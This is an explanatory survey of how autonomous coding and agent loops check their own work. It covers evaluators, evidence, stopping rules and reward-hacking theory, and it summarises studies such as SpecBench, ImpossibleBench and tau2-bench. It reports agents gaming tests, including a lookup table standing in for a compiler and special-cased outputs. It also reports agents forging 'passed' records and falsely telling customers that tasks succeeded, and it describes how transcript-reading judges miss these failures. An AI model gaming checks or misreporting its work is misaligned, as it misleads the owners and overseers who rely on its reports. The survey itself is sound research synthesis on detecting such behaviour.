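# Verification design in autonomous agent loops: evaluators, evidence and termination conditions

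## How an agent loop works and where it checks itself

An autonomous agent loop is a program that runs an AI agent repeatedly, checks its work between runs, and stops when some condition holds. An AI agent here is a language model connected to tools. Some of the text the model produces is a request to read a file or run a command. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result to the model. Without the loop, a person would have to review the agent's output and decide whether to send it back.

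Suppose an online shop has a program that computes the price of each order, and customers with discount codes sometimes pay the wrong amount. The program has forty tests, each of which compares the computed price of one order with the price the shop expects. Three of the tests fail. The shop's owner tells a coding agent to repair the program until its tests pass.

The agent runs the tests and reads which ones fail. It opens the file that handles discounts, finds that the program subtracts the discount after adding tax instead of before, and swaps the two steps. It runs the tests again. Two of the three failing tests now pass, but the third is off by a cent, so the agent changes how the program rounds. Its next output contains no request for a tool, only a message that the bug is fixed. A script then runs the forty tests itself, whereas without a loop the owner would check the work at this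 point. If any test fails, the script starts the agent again with the failures attached to the instruction; otherwise, it ends the run.

The agent that does the repair is the worker. The evaluator judges the worker's result. In the shop's case it is a test suite, and in other loops it can be a second model, a measurement or a person. The evaluator applies a check, which is the rule for accepting or rejecting a result. Here, all forty tests must pass. Evidence is information about a result that would probably differ if the worker had not done the task. The test results are evidence because a program that still got discounts wrong would probably fail some of the tests. The worker's closing message is much weaker evidence because a worker that had fixed nothing might have written the same message.

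A termination condition is any rule that ends the loop, whether or not the task succeeded. One kind is a bound, which is a limit on turns, time, money or tokens (the fragments of text providers count to measure a model's use) that software outside the model enforces, whatever the model outputs. For example, the owner might allow at most twenty restarts.

### One cycle inside another

"Loop" here refers to both an inner and an outer cycle. OpenAI's *Prompting*, a page in the Codex manual, describes the inner one. Codex, a coding agent, calls the model, performs the actions specified in the model's output, and repeats until the task is complete or the user cancels. Every coding agent has this inner loop built in, so users don't have to design it. The outer loop starts when the inner one stops. In *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, Macedo (2026) calls the design for the outer loop a loop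 specification. It consists of a trigger, a goal, an execution phase, a verification step, a stopping rule, and a memory stored on disk because the model retains nothing between runs. Macedo says a task needs a loop only if the result of one turn changes what happens in the next, so a job that runs the same way every night needs only a schedule.

In *The Coming Loop*, the programmer Armin Ronacher distinguishes the inner loop from the outer loop by who responds when the model reports that it has finished. He reviews the work himself in the inner loop, while in the outer loop the report goes to other software, which may send the model back to continue.

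*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents the agent loop in a couple of dozen lines of code. At each step, the program asks the model to reason and choose an action, executes the action, and adds the observation to a running record. The loop runs for at most fifty steps unless the user sets another limit. After each action, the program checks whether to exit. If the evaluator passes the state of the work, the program saves that state and returns success. If the program detects no progress over three steps, it hands the task to a person. It also checks whether the token budget has run out. Only the first of these exits means that the task is done, and its reliability depends on the evaluator.

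### From ReAct to the goal commands

The inner cycle took its present form in October 2022, when *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) had a language model alternate between written reasoning and actions. In one experiment, Google's PaLM-540B answered questions that required facts from several Wikipedia articles. It could search for an article, look up a phrase within it, or output a "finish" action with its answer. After each search or lookup, it received the text it had found. The model decided when to stop, and the loop contained no evaluator. The researchers scored the answers afterwards, and 27.4 percent matched the reference answer exactly.

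They also limited runs to seven steps for these questions and five for a second task, checking factual claims. They reported that longer runs did not help, since only about one percent of the runs that reached a right answer used the full number of steps. They described a frequent failure of this method, in which the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions and could not break out of the repetition.

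The outer cycle became popular through a much cruder version, a single line of Bash (the command language of Unix terminals) that Huntley presented in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*. The line sends a text file of instructions to a coding agent, waits for the agent to exit, and sends the same file again, forever. The loop is named after a character in *The Simpsons*. DreamHost's *The Ralph Wiggum Loop, From First Principles* dates the original example to July 2025.

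The loop repeats a request even after the agent reports that it has finished. Parsons, teaching the method in a workshop for AI Engineer, explained that on another inspection the agent may find a requirement it missed, despite its confident report. Each round starts with an empty memory, so only the files carry over, mainly the code and a to-do list from which the agent picks one item per round.

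The Bash line checks nothing, and Huntley put the checking into the instructions, which tell the agent to run the tests for whatever it has just changed. He used "backpressure" to mean anything that rejects bad code along the way, such as tests, a compiler's type system or a security scanner. He judged the run as a whole himself. He watched the output, threw away the to-do list several times, and sometimes woke up to a codebase that did not compile. He then had to choose between resetting it and writing new instructions to rescue it. He was using the method to build a new programming language, and wrote that he would never use it on an existing codebase.

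Others soon gave the loop a way to stop. *Self-Improving Coding Agents* (Osmani, January 2026) describes a version in which a script searches the agent's output for an agreed completion phrase and ends the loop when it appears. Anthropic's *Ralph Loop*, a plugin for its coding tool Claude Code, blocks the agent's attempts to exit and feeds the instructions back in until the agent prints such a phrase or the loop reaches an iteration limit.

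Vendors then built the outer cycle into their products. On 30 April 2026, Willison (2026) noted in *April 2026* that a new version of Codex had a `/goal` command, which he described as OpenAI's own version of the Ralph loop. *The /goal Command and the Verification Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) dates the Codex command's general availability to 21 May. Anthropic shipped a command of the same name in Claude Code on 12 May, according to the website Mythos.

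### Who declares the work finished

The two commands look alike to the user, who could type `/goal all tests pass` for the shop in either product. They differ in what can end the run. Sean Brownell, solutions director at Sprinklr, called this difference the most interesting part of the story in an email to VentureBeat.

In Codex, the same model does the work and audits it. The goal text is both the opening instruction and the completion criterion, and OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* requires the model to audit the objective against concrete evidence (files, test output, logs) before marking it complete. As Willison read it, OpenAI implemented the feature mainly through two prompts, which Codex inserts at the end of a turn, so the audit appears to be more an instruction to the model than a check that can block it. The model does not control pausing, clearing or stopping on budget, and OpenAI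 states that reaching the budget does not count as completing the goal.

In Claude Code, a second model judges whether the worker has met its goal. According to Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, the software sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model after each turn, and the model returns one of three verdicts: met, not yet met, or impossible. A "not yet met" verdict includes a short reason, which the worker uses as guidance for its next turn. The second model has no tools, so it cannot run tests or open files. It reads only the transcript, which records what the worker said and did and the tool outputs it received. Anthropic therefore advises users to write conditions that the worker's own output can demonstrate. Osmani (2026), in *Practical Loop Engineering*, warns that this evaluator checks only whether the transcript shows that the work meets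 the stated rules, not whether the work is good. Even a clause such as "stop after 20 turns" is not a strict limit, because the same model judges it from the conversation.

Claude Code also accepts a Stop hook, a rule in the user's settings file that can run a script whenever a turn finishes. Agentic Software Engineering's *Verify* recommends it as the deterministic option because the script keeps the agent from finishing until the tests have passed. In LangGraph and Google's Agent Development Kit, which are frameworks for building agents from scratch, developers who want a separate evaluator have to define it and write the termination logic themselves, according to VentureBeat.

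| Loop | Who or what declares the work finished | In the shop's case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ralph, as Huntley wrote it | A person, from outside | The owner reads the code and stops the script |
| Ralph plugin for Claude Code | The worker | The worker prints the agreed phrase |
| Codex `/goal` | The worker, after its own audit | The worker runs the tests, reads the output and marks the goal complete |
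| Claude Code `/goal` | A second model | The worker runs the tests and the second model reads the output in the transcript |
| Claude Code Stop hook with a script | Code that the user wrote | The script runs the tests after each turn |
| LangGraph, Google's Agent Development Kit | Code that the developer wrote | Whatever the developer programs |

There is only rough evidence of how people choose among such arrangements. Macedo classified fifty loops from a public catalogue, the Loop Library, by their main type of check. Twenty-five relied on something deterministic, such as a program's exit code, which gives the same answer every time, though that answer can be wrong. Ten relied on a rule applied to the text, such as a style checker, eleven on a model as judge, and one on a person. The remaining three waited for slower results from the field, such as a deployment. His classes overlap a little,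 since he puts exit codes in the first and tests in the last, and the shop's loop has both. He also read the catalogue entries without running the loops, so his figures reflect only written descriptions.

Macedo regards designing the check as the central skill in building a loop. Ronacher thinks the outer loop needs a signal just useful enough to drive another round, even if the signal isn't objective. He has seen loops succeed at translating existing code, performance experiments, security scans and research. These tasks either allow a mechanical comparison or produce findings that nobody intends to keep as code, so the two disagree less than it seems. Ronacher reports little success with code that has to last.

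### Two ways for a check to be wrong

An evaluator either accepts or rejects a result, and the result either does the task or does not, which makes four cases. In the shop's loop, the program does the task if it charges the right price for every order, including orders that no test contains.

| | All forty tests pass, so the evaluator accepts | A test fails, so the evaluator rejects |
| --- | --- | --- |
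| **The program charges the right prices** | Correct acceptance | **False rejection.** One test fetches an exchange rate from a server that did not respond |
| **The program still charges some wrong prices** | **False acceptance.** No test contains an order with two discount codes, and those orders still come out wrong | Correct rejection |

A false acceptance is a verdict that passes a result that does not do the task, and a false rejection is one that fails a result that does. The loop has access only to the verdict, shown in the table's columns. Somebody has to check by other means whether the prices are right to know which row the result belongs in.

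False rejections are easy to find in practice. Yao and colleagues read a sample of ReAct answers that exact matching had marked wrong and judged that 29 percent were right but worded differently from the reference. This scoring took place after the runs had ended, so it could not mislead the worker, but inside a loop the same verdict would have sent the worker back to change a correct answer. A false acceptance instead ends the loop, so no later round checks the result.

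VentureBeat describes an agent migrating code that finished its run with every indicator green, although several pieces had never compiled, and nobody noticed for days. A worker can also satisfy the check without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Huntley encountered a mild form of this in placeholder code, which compiles but does little else, and he eventually forbade it in his instructions in capital letters. A run may also never end. ReAct's repeating runs hit a limit after seven steps, but the one-line Ralph loop continues until somebody stops it.

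## Why the check becomes the objective

The shop's owner wants a program that charges every customer the right price, but the loop accepts any program that passes the forty tests. The loop's effective objective is what it selects for given its check, which here is passing those tests.

The argument that such a loop will return unwanted work has three premises:

1. The loop keeps only results that the check accepts.
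2. The check accepts some results that do not do the task.
3. The worker can reach some of those results more easily than a result that does the task.

If all three conditions hold, the loop will tend to return wrong results that pass the check. One condition, that the loop keeps only accepted results, holds for any loop that runs until the check passes. Another, that the check accepts some wrong results, nearly always holds for tests. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) describes test suites as essentially lists of inputs and expected outputs, which typically cannot specify everything a program should do. The shop's customers can place an endless variety of orders, and the tests cover forty. Other evaluators have the same problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a flawed evaluator that gives a valid proof and a fabricated argument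 the same score.

The premise about ease is the one that could be false. If a correct repair were always the easiest way to pass, the holes in the tests would do no harm. A correct repair probably is the easiest way for the shop's main bug, since the worker only has to swap two steps. This is less clear for the order that is off by a cent, because the worker could either find out how the shop rounds or write an exception for that one order, and the check would accept both. The survey hypothesises that optimisation moves into an evaluator's blind spots because high scores take less computation to reach there.

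### What a safe check would require

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when optimising a proxy could make things worse. Their setting is reinforcement learning, where an agent follows a policy (a rule for choosing actions) and collects reward. Write J for the total reward a policy earns on average. A proxy reward and the true reward are *hackable* if the policies under consideration include some π and π′ for which

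J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is *unhackable*, meaning that no switch that raises the proxy can lower the true reward.

In one example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, despite omitting the kitchen. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner would prefer the other two clean. So a proxy can safely omit things if together they matter no more than any single thing it includes.

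The robot has only eight policies, one for each set of rooms. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor a copy of the true ranking. Once the set includes all policies that act at random to some degree, an unhackable proxy must either give every policy the same value or rank all of them exactly as the true reward does.

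Language models act at random to some degree, so a check that looks safe when the owner compares single programs can still favor the worse worker. Suppose the shop's forty tests never reject a correct program, and their only fault is that none of them contains an order with two discount codes. Then no accepted program is worse than a rejected one. But suppose one worker repairs the program correctly half the time and otherwise leaves a test failing, while another always returns a program that passes every test and gets double discounts wrong. The second worker passes twice as often, even though it never does the task.

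Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict". It counts pairs of policies that no search would come across, and they stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition closer to practice, which starts from a base policy, the agent's behaviour before optimisation. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that base policy, and it is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this as the less strict of the two definitions. For a loop, the test is whether the result it returns is worse than a single unchecked attempt by the same worker. Reward hacking in the everyday sense, satisfying the check without doing the task, does not require such a decline.

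### A worker that means well

One objection is that a coding agent has read the owner's instruction, can usually tell that the tests are there to catch pricing errors, and has had training meant to make it do what users intend. Such an agent would use a failing test to find where the program is wrong. It would seldom submit the easy wrong results, so it would hardly matter that the check accepts them.

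Some models come close to this. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) provides coding tasks whose tests contradict the written specification, so a model can pass only by gaming the tests. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave tasks of this kind to three Claude models. Opus 5.5 passed 2.8 percent of them and Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7 percent, but Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7 percent. Adding one sentence that told Sonnet not to write special cases for the tests cut its passes from 22 to 1 on the same 60 tasks. Ghosh is the paper's only author and works at a small lab, but the effect is far too large to be noise.

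GPT-5 gamed 54 percent of the tasks in one part of *ImpossibleBench*, even though the prompts discouraged it. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 software projects that would each take an expert 40 to 400 hours, and found reward hacking in 13.8 percent of 1,300 runs. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) found that agents sometimes invented a replacement for a missing piece of software, and that telling them not to reduced this but did not prevent it.

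Training can create a tendency to game checks as well as suppress it. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) studied models trained on coding tasks with a flawed evaluator. The models visibly hacked the evaluator only once they had developed a measurable ability to predict what it would accept. Instruction tuning seemed to strengthen that ability, while the models' safety behaviour partly kept them from acting on it. So whether a worker games its check depends on the model, its training and the wording of the prompt, and an owner can influence at least the wording.

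The loop also selects among results, and it can keep a bad result that passes the check even if the worker isn't trying to game the check. Program repair tools from before language models show this clearly because they had no intentions. They generated candidate patches and kept those that passed the tests. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) cites one study in which 73 to 81 percent of the patches passed the tests without properly fixing the bug, and another in which the figure was 92 to 98 percent for the three tools examined. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) treats reward hacking as a property of the evaluator rather than of the agents, and says it gets worse as the system searches harder.

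Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, shows selection at work in a model small enough to calculate exactly. A generator produces one of five outputs with fixed probabilities, and a scorer overrates the two rarest:

| Output | Probability | True value | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
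| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

A single output has an average true value of 0.31. If a program draws several outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, the average true value first rises to about 0.68 as the pool grows, because larger pools more often contain c. It then falls, because still larger pools nearly always contain d or e. With 100 draws, Wahi's formula gives 0.29, slightly worse than no selection, and with thousands it approaches 0.10. The scorer would look accurate in a test on ordinary outputs, since its scores correlate with the true values at 0.93 (a figure calculated from the table). Its errors are in outputs too rare to affect that correlation, but a large pool is likely to contain one of them, and the program keeps it because it scores highest.

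Wahi also shows that a scorer's errors harm selection only when they change which output scores highest. A scorer that adds the same amount to every true value gets every score wrong but still ranks all outputs correctly, so selecting by its scores does no damage.

Good intentions therefore help by changing the probabilities in the table. A worker that follows the owner's intent will rarely write an exception for a single order. But if neither it nor the tests have considered orders with two discount codes, it will return a program that gets them wrong, and the loop will accept that program as readily as a correct one. A well-meaning worker that cannot find the right repair is also a steady source of honest wrong attempts, and the loop ends at the first one that passes. (How quickly such passes accumulate over retries is a separate calculation.)

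### SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, May 2026) provides the largest direct measurement of this effect in coding loops. It has 30 systems-programming tasks, whose reference solutions range from about 1,500 lines for a JSON parser to about 110,000 lines for an operating-system kernel. The worker gets a written specification, starter code with empty functions, and visible tests that it can run while it works. Each visible test exercises one feature.

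Afterwards the researchers run held-out tests on the same task, which the worker never sees or gets feedback from. These tests combine features. In the database task, for instance, separate visible tests cover joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups, and a held-out test requires all three in one query. The specification already calls for such combinations, and the reference solutions pass both sets of tests. Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap as the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate. A database that passes every visible test and 35 percent of the held-out ones has a gap of 65 points.

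The experiments, about two thousand in all, used Codex (on GPT-5.2-Codex), Claude Code (on Claude Opus 4.6) and the open-source coding tool OpenCode (on several other models). OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. Nearly all combinations of tool and model scored close to full marks on the visible tests, so those scores barely distinguished good programs from bad ones. Scores on the held-out tests varied widely.

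The gap grew with the size of the task, measured in lines of the reference solution. According to the paper's abstract, it grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code, but the body gives 27 points and applies that figure to the 90th percentile, the gap that only one run in ten exceeds. Code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R-squared of 0.21). The worst gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and failed every held-out one.

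Zhao and colleagues attribute the growth to the connections between a program's parts, which multiply faster than tests of single features. Thinner testing may also contribute. On average, SpecBench's short tasks have 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines of code, about one per 96 lines, while its long tasks have 54 tests for 45,600 lines, or one per 844. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of size from that of thin testing. The combination may be realistic, since owners of real projects rarely add tests in proportion to code. Some individual scores are also coarse. One of the two database tasks has only 11 held-out tests, so a single test changes its score by nine points.

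### More search and better choosing

The researchers ran the workers inside three outer loops. Linear, which is Huntley's Ralph loop, revises one program step by step and returns the version from the last round. Autoresearch also revises one program step by step but keeps the version with the best visible score. AIDE grows a tree of candidate programs and keeps extending the most promising one.

No strategy was best throughout. Codex got its highest held-out score under AIDE and its largest gap under Autoresearch, whereas OpenCode had its largest gap under AIDE. Claude Code's gap was 43 to 48 points under all three strategies, including Linear, which never picks a winner by score. Choosing among finished candidates therefore cannot explain most of Claude Code's gap. Most of it must arise earlier, as the visible tests influence what the worker changes in each round. Three of the four *SpecBench*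 authors also helped to create AIDE, though the results do not particularly favor it.

A clear case of selection comes from the task of writing a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. Partway through one AIDE run, Codex had a real compiler of 7,900 lines. It later produced a 2,900-line program that only looked up stored outputs for the visible test programs, and AIDE chose that program over the compiler.

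| Program from the same run | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Genuine compiler, 7,900 lines | 53% | 43% |
| Lookup table, 2,900 lines | 97% | 0% |

These two programs meet Skalse and colleagues' strict definition of a hackable pair, because moving from one to the other raises the proxy and lowers performance on the task. Most of the gaps in SpecBench don't involve such a drop in performance. A database that goes from passing no tests to passing 100 percent of visible tests and 35 percent of held-out tests has improved on both, and the gap measures only how far the visible score overstates the improvement.

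In SpecBench, longer searches did not reliably fix brittle programs. The typical gap stayed above zero at every step. It rose late in the search for Codex and Claude Code, and was flattest for Autoresearch. The worst gaps persisted and often grew.

An earlier study by the same group, attached to the paper, found a steeper trend. In that study, agents sped up small programs for graphics processors. The visible measure was how fast each program ran in isolation, and the held-out measure was how fast a whole AI model trained with that program built in. Success on the visible measure exceeded success on the held-out measure by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 after 100. The researchers classified a case as reward hacking whenever the isolated program got faster but training did not. This can overcount reward hacking, because a legitimate speedup to a program that takes up little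 of the training time may not noticeably speed up training as a whole.

Another intervention had the agent review its own history for signs that it was exploiting the benchmark. On the graphics programs, this lowered the rate of exploitation from 78.5 to about 60 percent in two of four settings and had no effect in the other two. On a second benchmark, of optimisation puzzles, it raised the rate from 44 to 65 percent in one of the settings where it had previously helped.

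*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) reaches a milder conclusion about long loops. When its agents went back over their own code, 69 to 81 percent of runs never changed after the initial attempt, and at most 2.9 percent of rounds lowered quality. It calls such a loop "wasteful rather than dangerous". The two findings can both hold because selection needs variety, and a worker that keeps returning the same program gives the loop nothing to select from. The gap between the visible and held-out scores can also widen without any loss of quality, if the visible score climbs while the held-out score stays the same. More rounds are dangerous mainly when the worker keeps producing new candidates and the check decides among them.

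### Gaming or inability

Zhao and colleagues' own data cast doubt on their general claim that a positive gap reflects the agent gaming the proxy. Models with lower scores on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, had larger gaps because their held-out scores were lower, while their visible scores were about as high as those of stronger models. We would expect this pattern if the weaker models could make each feature pass on its own but could not design a program in which the features work together. When the researchers inspected the programs, they found that deliberate exploits were rare. Failures to combine features were much more common, and the researchers say these are not deliberate.

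The trend was reversed on *ImpossibleBench*, where inability cannot produce a pass. Among the 2025 models tested, more capable ones generally gamed the tests more, though newer Claude models did so less than an older one. Ghosh's later results follow neither trend, with Sonnet far above both the stronger Opus and the weaker Haiku. Gaming and inability seem to vary separately from model to model, and a gap in pass rates combines the two. *Countdown-Code* (2026) states that passing visible tests while failing hidden ones "is not, by itself, evidence of reward hacking."

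Several kinds of evidence would separate the two:

- **Changing the instruction while keeping the task.** The sentence that nearly ended Sonnet's gaming left its success on solvable versions of the tasks unchanged. A request not to game the tests should shrink a gap that comes from gaming. It should do little for a worker that cannot write the program.
- **Showing the worker harder tests.** Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set. On one database task the gap dropped from 35 to 9 points, so the worker had been able to do the work and had lacked the signal. On the compiler task the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it hardly moved, which points to real difficulty.
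- **Reading the code.** *Countdown-Code* has a monitor look for values copied from the visible tests or answers written directly into the program. It computes the hacking rate only among solutions that pass the visible tests, because a model that fails all of them would otherwise look perfectly honest. The same caution applies to SpecBench, where a compiler that does not work at all has a gap of zero.
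- **Reading the reasoning.** *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports models that state the rules of a game, dismiss the legitimate moves and then break the rules, often by repeating the same trick. It is hard to put that down to a misunderstanding.

A gap between visible and held-out test results can also arise when the worker is capable and is not gaming the tests. Zhao and colleagues tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human supervision. The compiler had passed all of the more than 900 programs in the standard test suite its developers used. On SpecBench, it passed 97.8 percent of the visible tests and 83.3 percent of the held-out ones. The median gap for unsupervised AIDE runs on the same task was 55 points, compared with 14.5 for the compiler.

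That comparison makes the supervised compiler look better than it is, because 150 of the 299 held-out tests come from the suite its developers had used. If it passes all of those, its score on the remaining tests is about 66 percent. Nearly all its failures came from accepting invalid programs that a C compiler should reject. The standard suite contains only valid programs, so no test had failed for that reason during development.

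## Claims and evidence: what shows that a task is done

The owner of a loop often knows less about the result than the compiler's developers did. If the shop's worker finishes with the message "all tests pass", that message is a claim, meaning a statement that the task is done.

The worker could support the claim by pasting its test output into the message, but it might paste only part of the output, or output from before its last change. The test runner, the program that executes the tests, could write the results to a log file. This prevents copying mistakes, but the log still covers only the run the worker chose to start. Or a script outside the worker could run the forty tests on the finished program. If the program fails a test, this fresh run will very probably reveal it, whereas the worker's message might be the same as if every test had passed.

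The strength of evidence depends on how much more likely it is after a success than after a failure. If a worker writes "all tests pass" after every success and after half of its failures, the message is twice as likely after a success, so it only doubles the odds that the task is done. A log that shows forty passes after every success and after one failure in a hundred multiplies the odds by a hundred.

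*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) distinguishes hard evidence from soft evidence. A procedure can verify hard evidence against something external, such as a repository or a database, without trusting the agent's internal state. Repeating a test run or comparing two database snapshots provides hard evidence. A model's written reasoning is soft evidence, because accepting it means trusting the model's report about itself.

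### Four properties, and what happens when one is missing

Evidence that a task is done should come from outside the worker, be fresh, apply to the exact version being judged, and be relevant to the task. Evidence with only three of these properties can still mislead.

*Nidus* (2026), which describes a system for AI-assisted engineering, reports a case in which an agent filed records for features it had never tested. The records carried the status "passed" and named a governance audit as witness. They would have been good evidence if an audit had produced them, but they came from the agent itself. Forged and altered evidence raises further problems, which depend on what the worker can access. Evidence can come from outside the worker without coming from another person or model. In *Loop Engineering*, Pang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ask only that it come from a system other than the one that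 took the action, where this is practical.

Evidence can stop being fresh even when nobody has changed the program. Suppose the script runs the forty tests on Monday and they all pass. On Tuesday a colleague makes a mistake in the tax table that the program reads. Monday's results are genuine and come from the right tests of the right program, but the shop is now charging wrong prices.

Pang and colleagues observed a version mismatch at MewDesign, the commercial design product they work on, where five agent loops plan, write, review and release code. At 14:16 one day, the system confirmed that a new build was running properly in the test environment. At 14:59, a review led to a new version of the code, and the system cancelled the earlier approval and evidence. When the reviewing agent inspected the new version an hour later, the automatic checks had passed, but for an earlier state of the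 project, so the agent stopped. This single episode from the researchers' own product doesn't show how often such a system would catch outdated evidence.

A new version can easily be worse than the one before it. In *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Gao, Yang and Yang had agents repair 30 small programs and forced them to revise three times in each of 900 runs. With current traces, the share of runs whose current program was correct fell from 82.0 percent after one revision to 67.3 percent after two, while the share that had been correct at some point rose to 84.7 percent. So in roughly one run in six, a record of success would have been out of date because the current program was wrong. The forced revisions matter, because the agents in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* were free to leave their code alone and rarely damaged it.

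A deployment server returns a success code when it accepts a request to install a new version. The code comes from outside the worker, is seconds old and concerns the right version, but it lacks the relevance needed to show that the new version is running. It shows only that the server accepted the request, and customers may still be using the old version. After this happened at MewDesign, Pang and colleagues made their system check which version was running and whether it was healthy. They treat a local test, a successful build, an accepted deployment request and a health check as evidence for different claims, and don't substitute one for another.

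Their system stores each piece of evidence as a record of the claim, the artifact, its version, the verifier, the result and the time. Write G for the current state of the project, H(G) for its current version, and E_req for the claims that need evidence. The system may close a task only if

for every claim q in E_req, there is a record e with e.claim = q, e.version = H(G) and e.result = pass.

Pang and colleagues call this requirement freshness, but the formula as written compares versions rather than times. Monday's test results would still satisfy it on Tuesday, because the program's version is the same and only the tax table has changed.

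### False success

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often agents claim that a task is done when it is not, which he calls false success. He took 9,876 runs from the public leaderboard of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated customer-service requests. A run passes if the final state of its environment, such as the booking database, matches the correct one. The agents, which came from eight model families including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, failed in 1,730 runs.

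Advani sorted these failures by searching each agent's last message for typical phrases. A failure counted as a false success if the message contained a phrase such as "your refund has been processed", and as an honest failure if it contained "I'm unable to" or mentioned a transfer to a human. Failures whose messages had both kinds of phrase, or neither, were classed as ambiguous. A human check of 200 failures agreed with this sorting in 91.5 percent of cases.

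| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

These figures limit how strongly a confident closing message can indicate success. Across the airline and retail domains, agents succeeded in 78 percent of runs. Even if every successful run had ended with such a message, only 88 percent of the runs with one would have succeeded (calculated from Advani's counts), so an owner who accepted every confident message would be wrong about one time in eight.

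The share of failures that were false successes varied widely between models. It was 13 percent for GPT-5.2 and 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. In the runs Advani inspected, Qwen3-Max-Thinking explained in its reasoning why the action should have worked instead of checking the database, then told the customer that it had worked.

In telecom, unlike the other domains, the simulated customer can also check and change the state of the system. Having a second party who can check may make agents less likely to claim success falsely. But this is one domain with 15 false successes, and its tasks also differ in other ways, such as involving phone troubleshooting rather than refunds. Advani presents the comparison as a hypothesis, not a causal finding.

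His second set of runs comes from AppWorld, where coding agents carry out personal tasks such as payments and shopping through software interfaces. Each agent writes "success" or "fail" into a database field, so nobody has to interpret its wording. The agents reported success in 75.8 percent of the 1,879 failed runs with an explicit status.

That number covers only agents that ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, all from 2024 or earlier. Advani also kept only two of the four agent designs, because the other two wrote "success" whenever they finished and never wrote "fail". He left out runs that stopped without a status. In the two designs he kept, 24 percent of the runs with a status had succeeded, compared with 29 percent of those that reported success (again calculated from his tables). A report of success from these agents was therefore almost worthless as evidence,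 but a report of failure was always right.

### Judges that read the transcript

Advani tested whether a second model could spot false successes by reading the transcript. Five models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) judged tau2-bench runs without being able to query the database. Each model used five prompts: one presented the full transcript, one left out the agent's closing message, one added a checklist, one left out everything the agent had said, and one asked for a turn-by-turn assessment.

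He scored the judges by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a judge considers a randomly chosen false success more likely to be a failure than a randomly chosen real success, with ties counting as half. A judge that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1.

The highest score for any judge under any prompt was 0.640, for Sonnet 4.5 with the closing message removed. It scored 0.632 when given the full task specification, including the expected actions. Removing the closing message raised the scores of four of the five judges, which fits Advani's explanation that confident language misleads them. But there were only about a hundred runs of each kind, so differences of a few hundredths could be due to chance. All five judges date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better.

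Advani got better results than the judges with much simpler classifiers, which count the words and word pairs in a transcript, give more weight to rare ones, and learn from labelled examples which of them accompany false success. They reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 on tasks absent from the training data, and a neural network with 184 million parameters did no better. When one of the classifiers picked out the most suspicious tenth of runs for human review, it caught 72 percent of the false successes, while the best judge caught 13 percent. Half of the runs it picked out were false alarms.

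The comparison favoured the classifiers, because they had been trained on labelled runs from the same benchmark and the judges had not. When classifiers trained on airline tasks were tested on retail tasks, or the reverse, their scores fell to between 0.66 and 0.70, not far above the best judge's. A hundred labelled examples of each kind from the new domain brought the simplest classifier back to 0.83. So an owner who wants such a classifier first needs another way to establish which runs succeeded.

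All the runs in the AppWorld comparison had failed, and the task was to separate those that reported success from those that reported failure. A classifier scored 0.95 and the judges at most 0.54, an even wider gap, but a judge that recognised every run as a failure would give them all the same score and get 0.5. The owner could also read the agent's report directly from the status field. Only the tau2-bench result is therefore evidence against the judges.

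Advani recommends his classifiers for deciding which runs a person should look at. When the stakes are higher, he recommends comparing the agent's report directly with the state of the environment. If an agent reports a refund of $686, this means checking whether the payment system shows that refund.

### The right result by the wrong route

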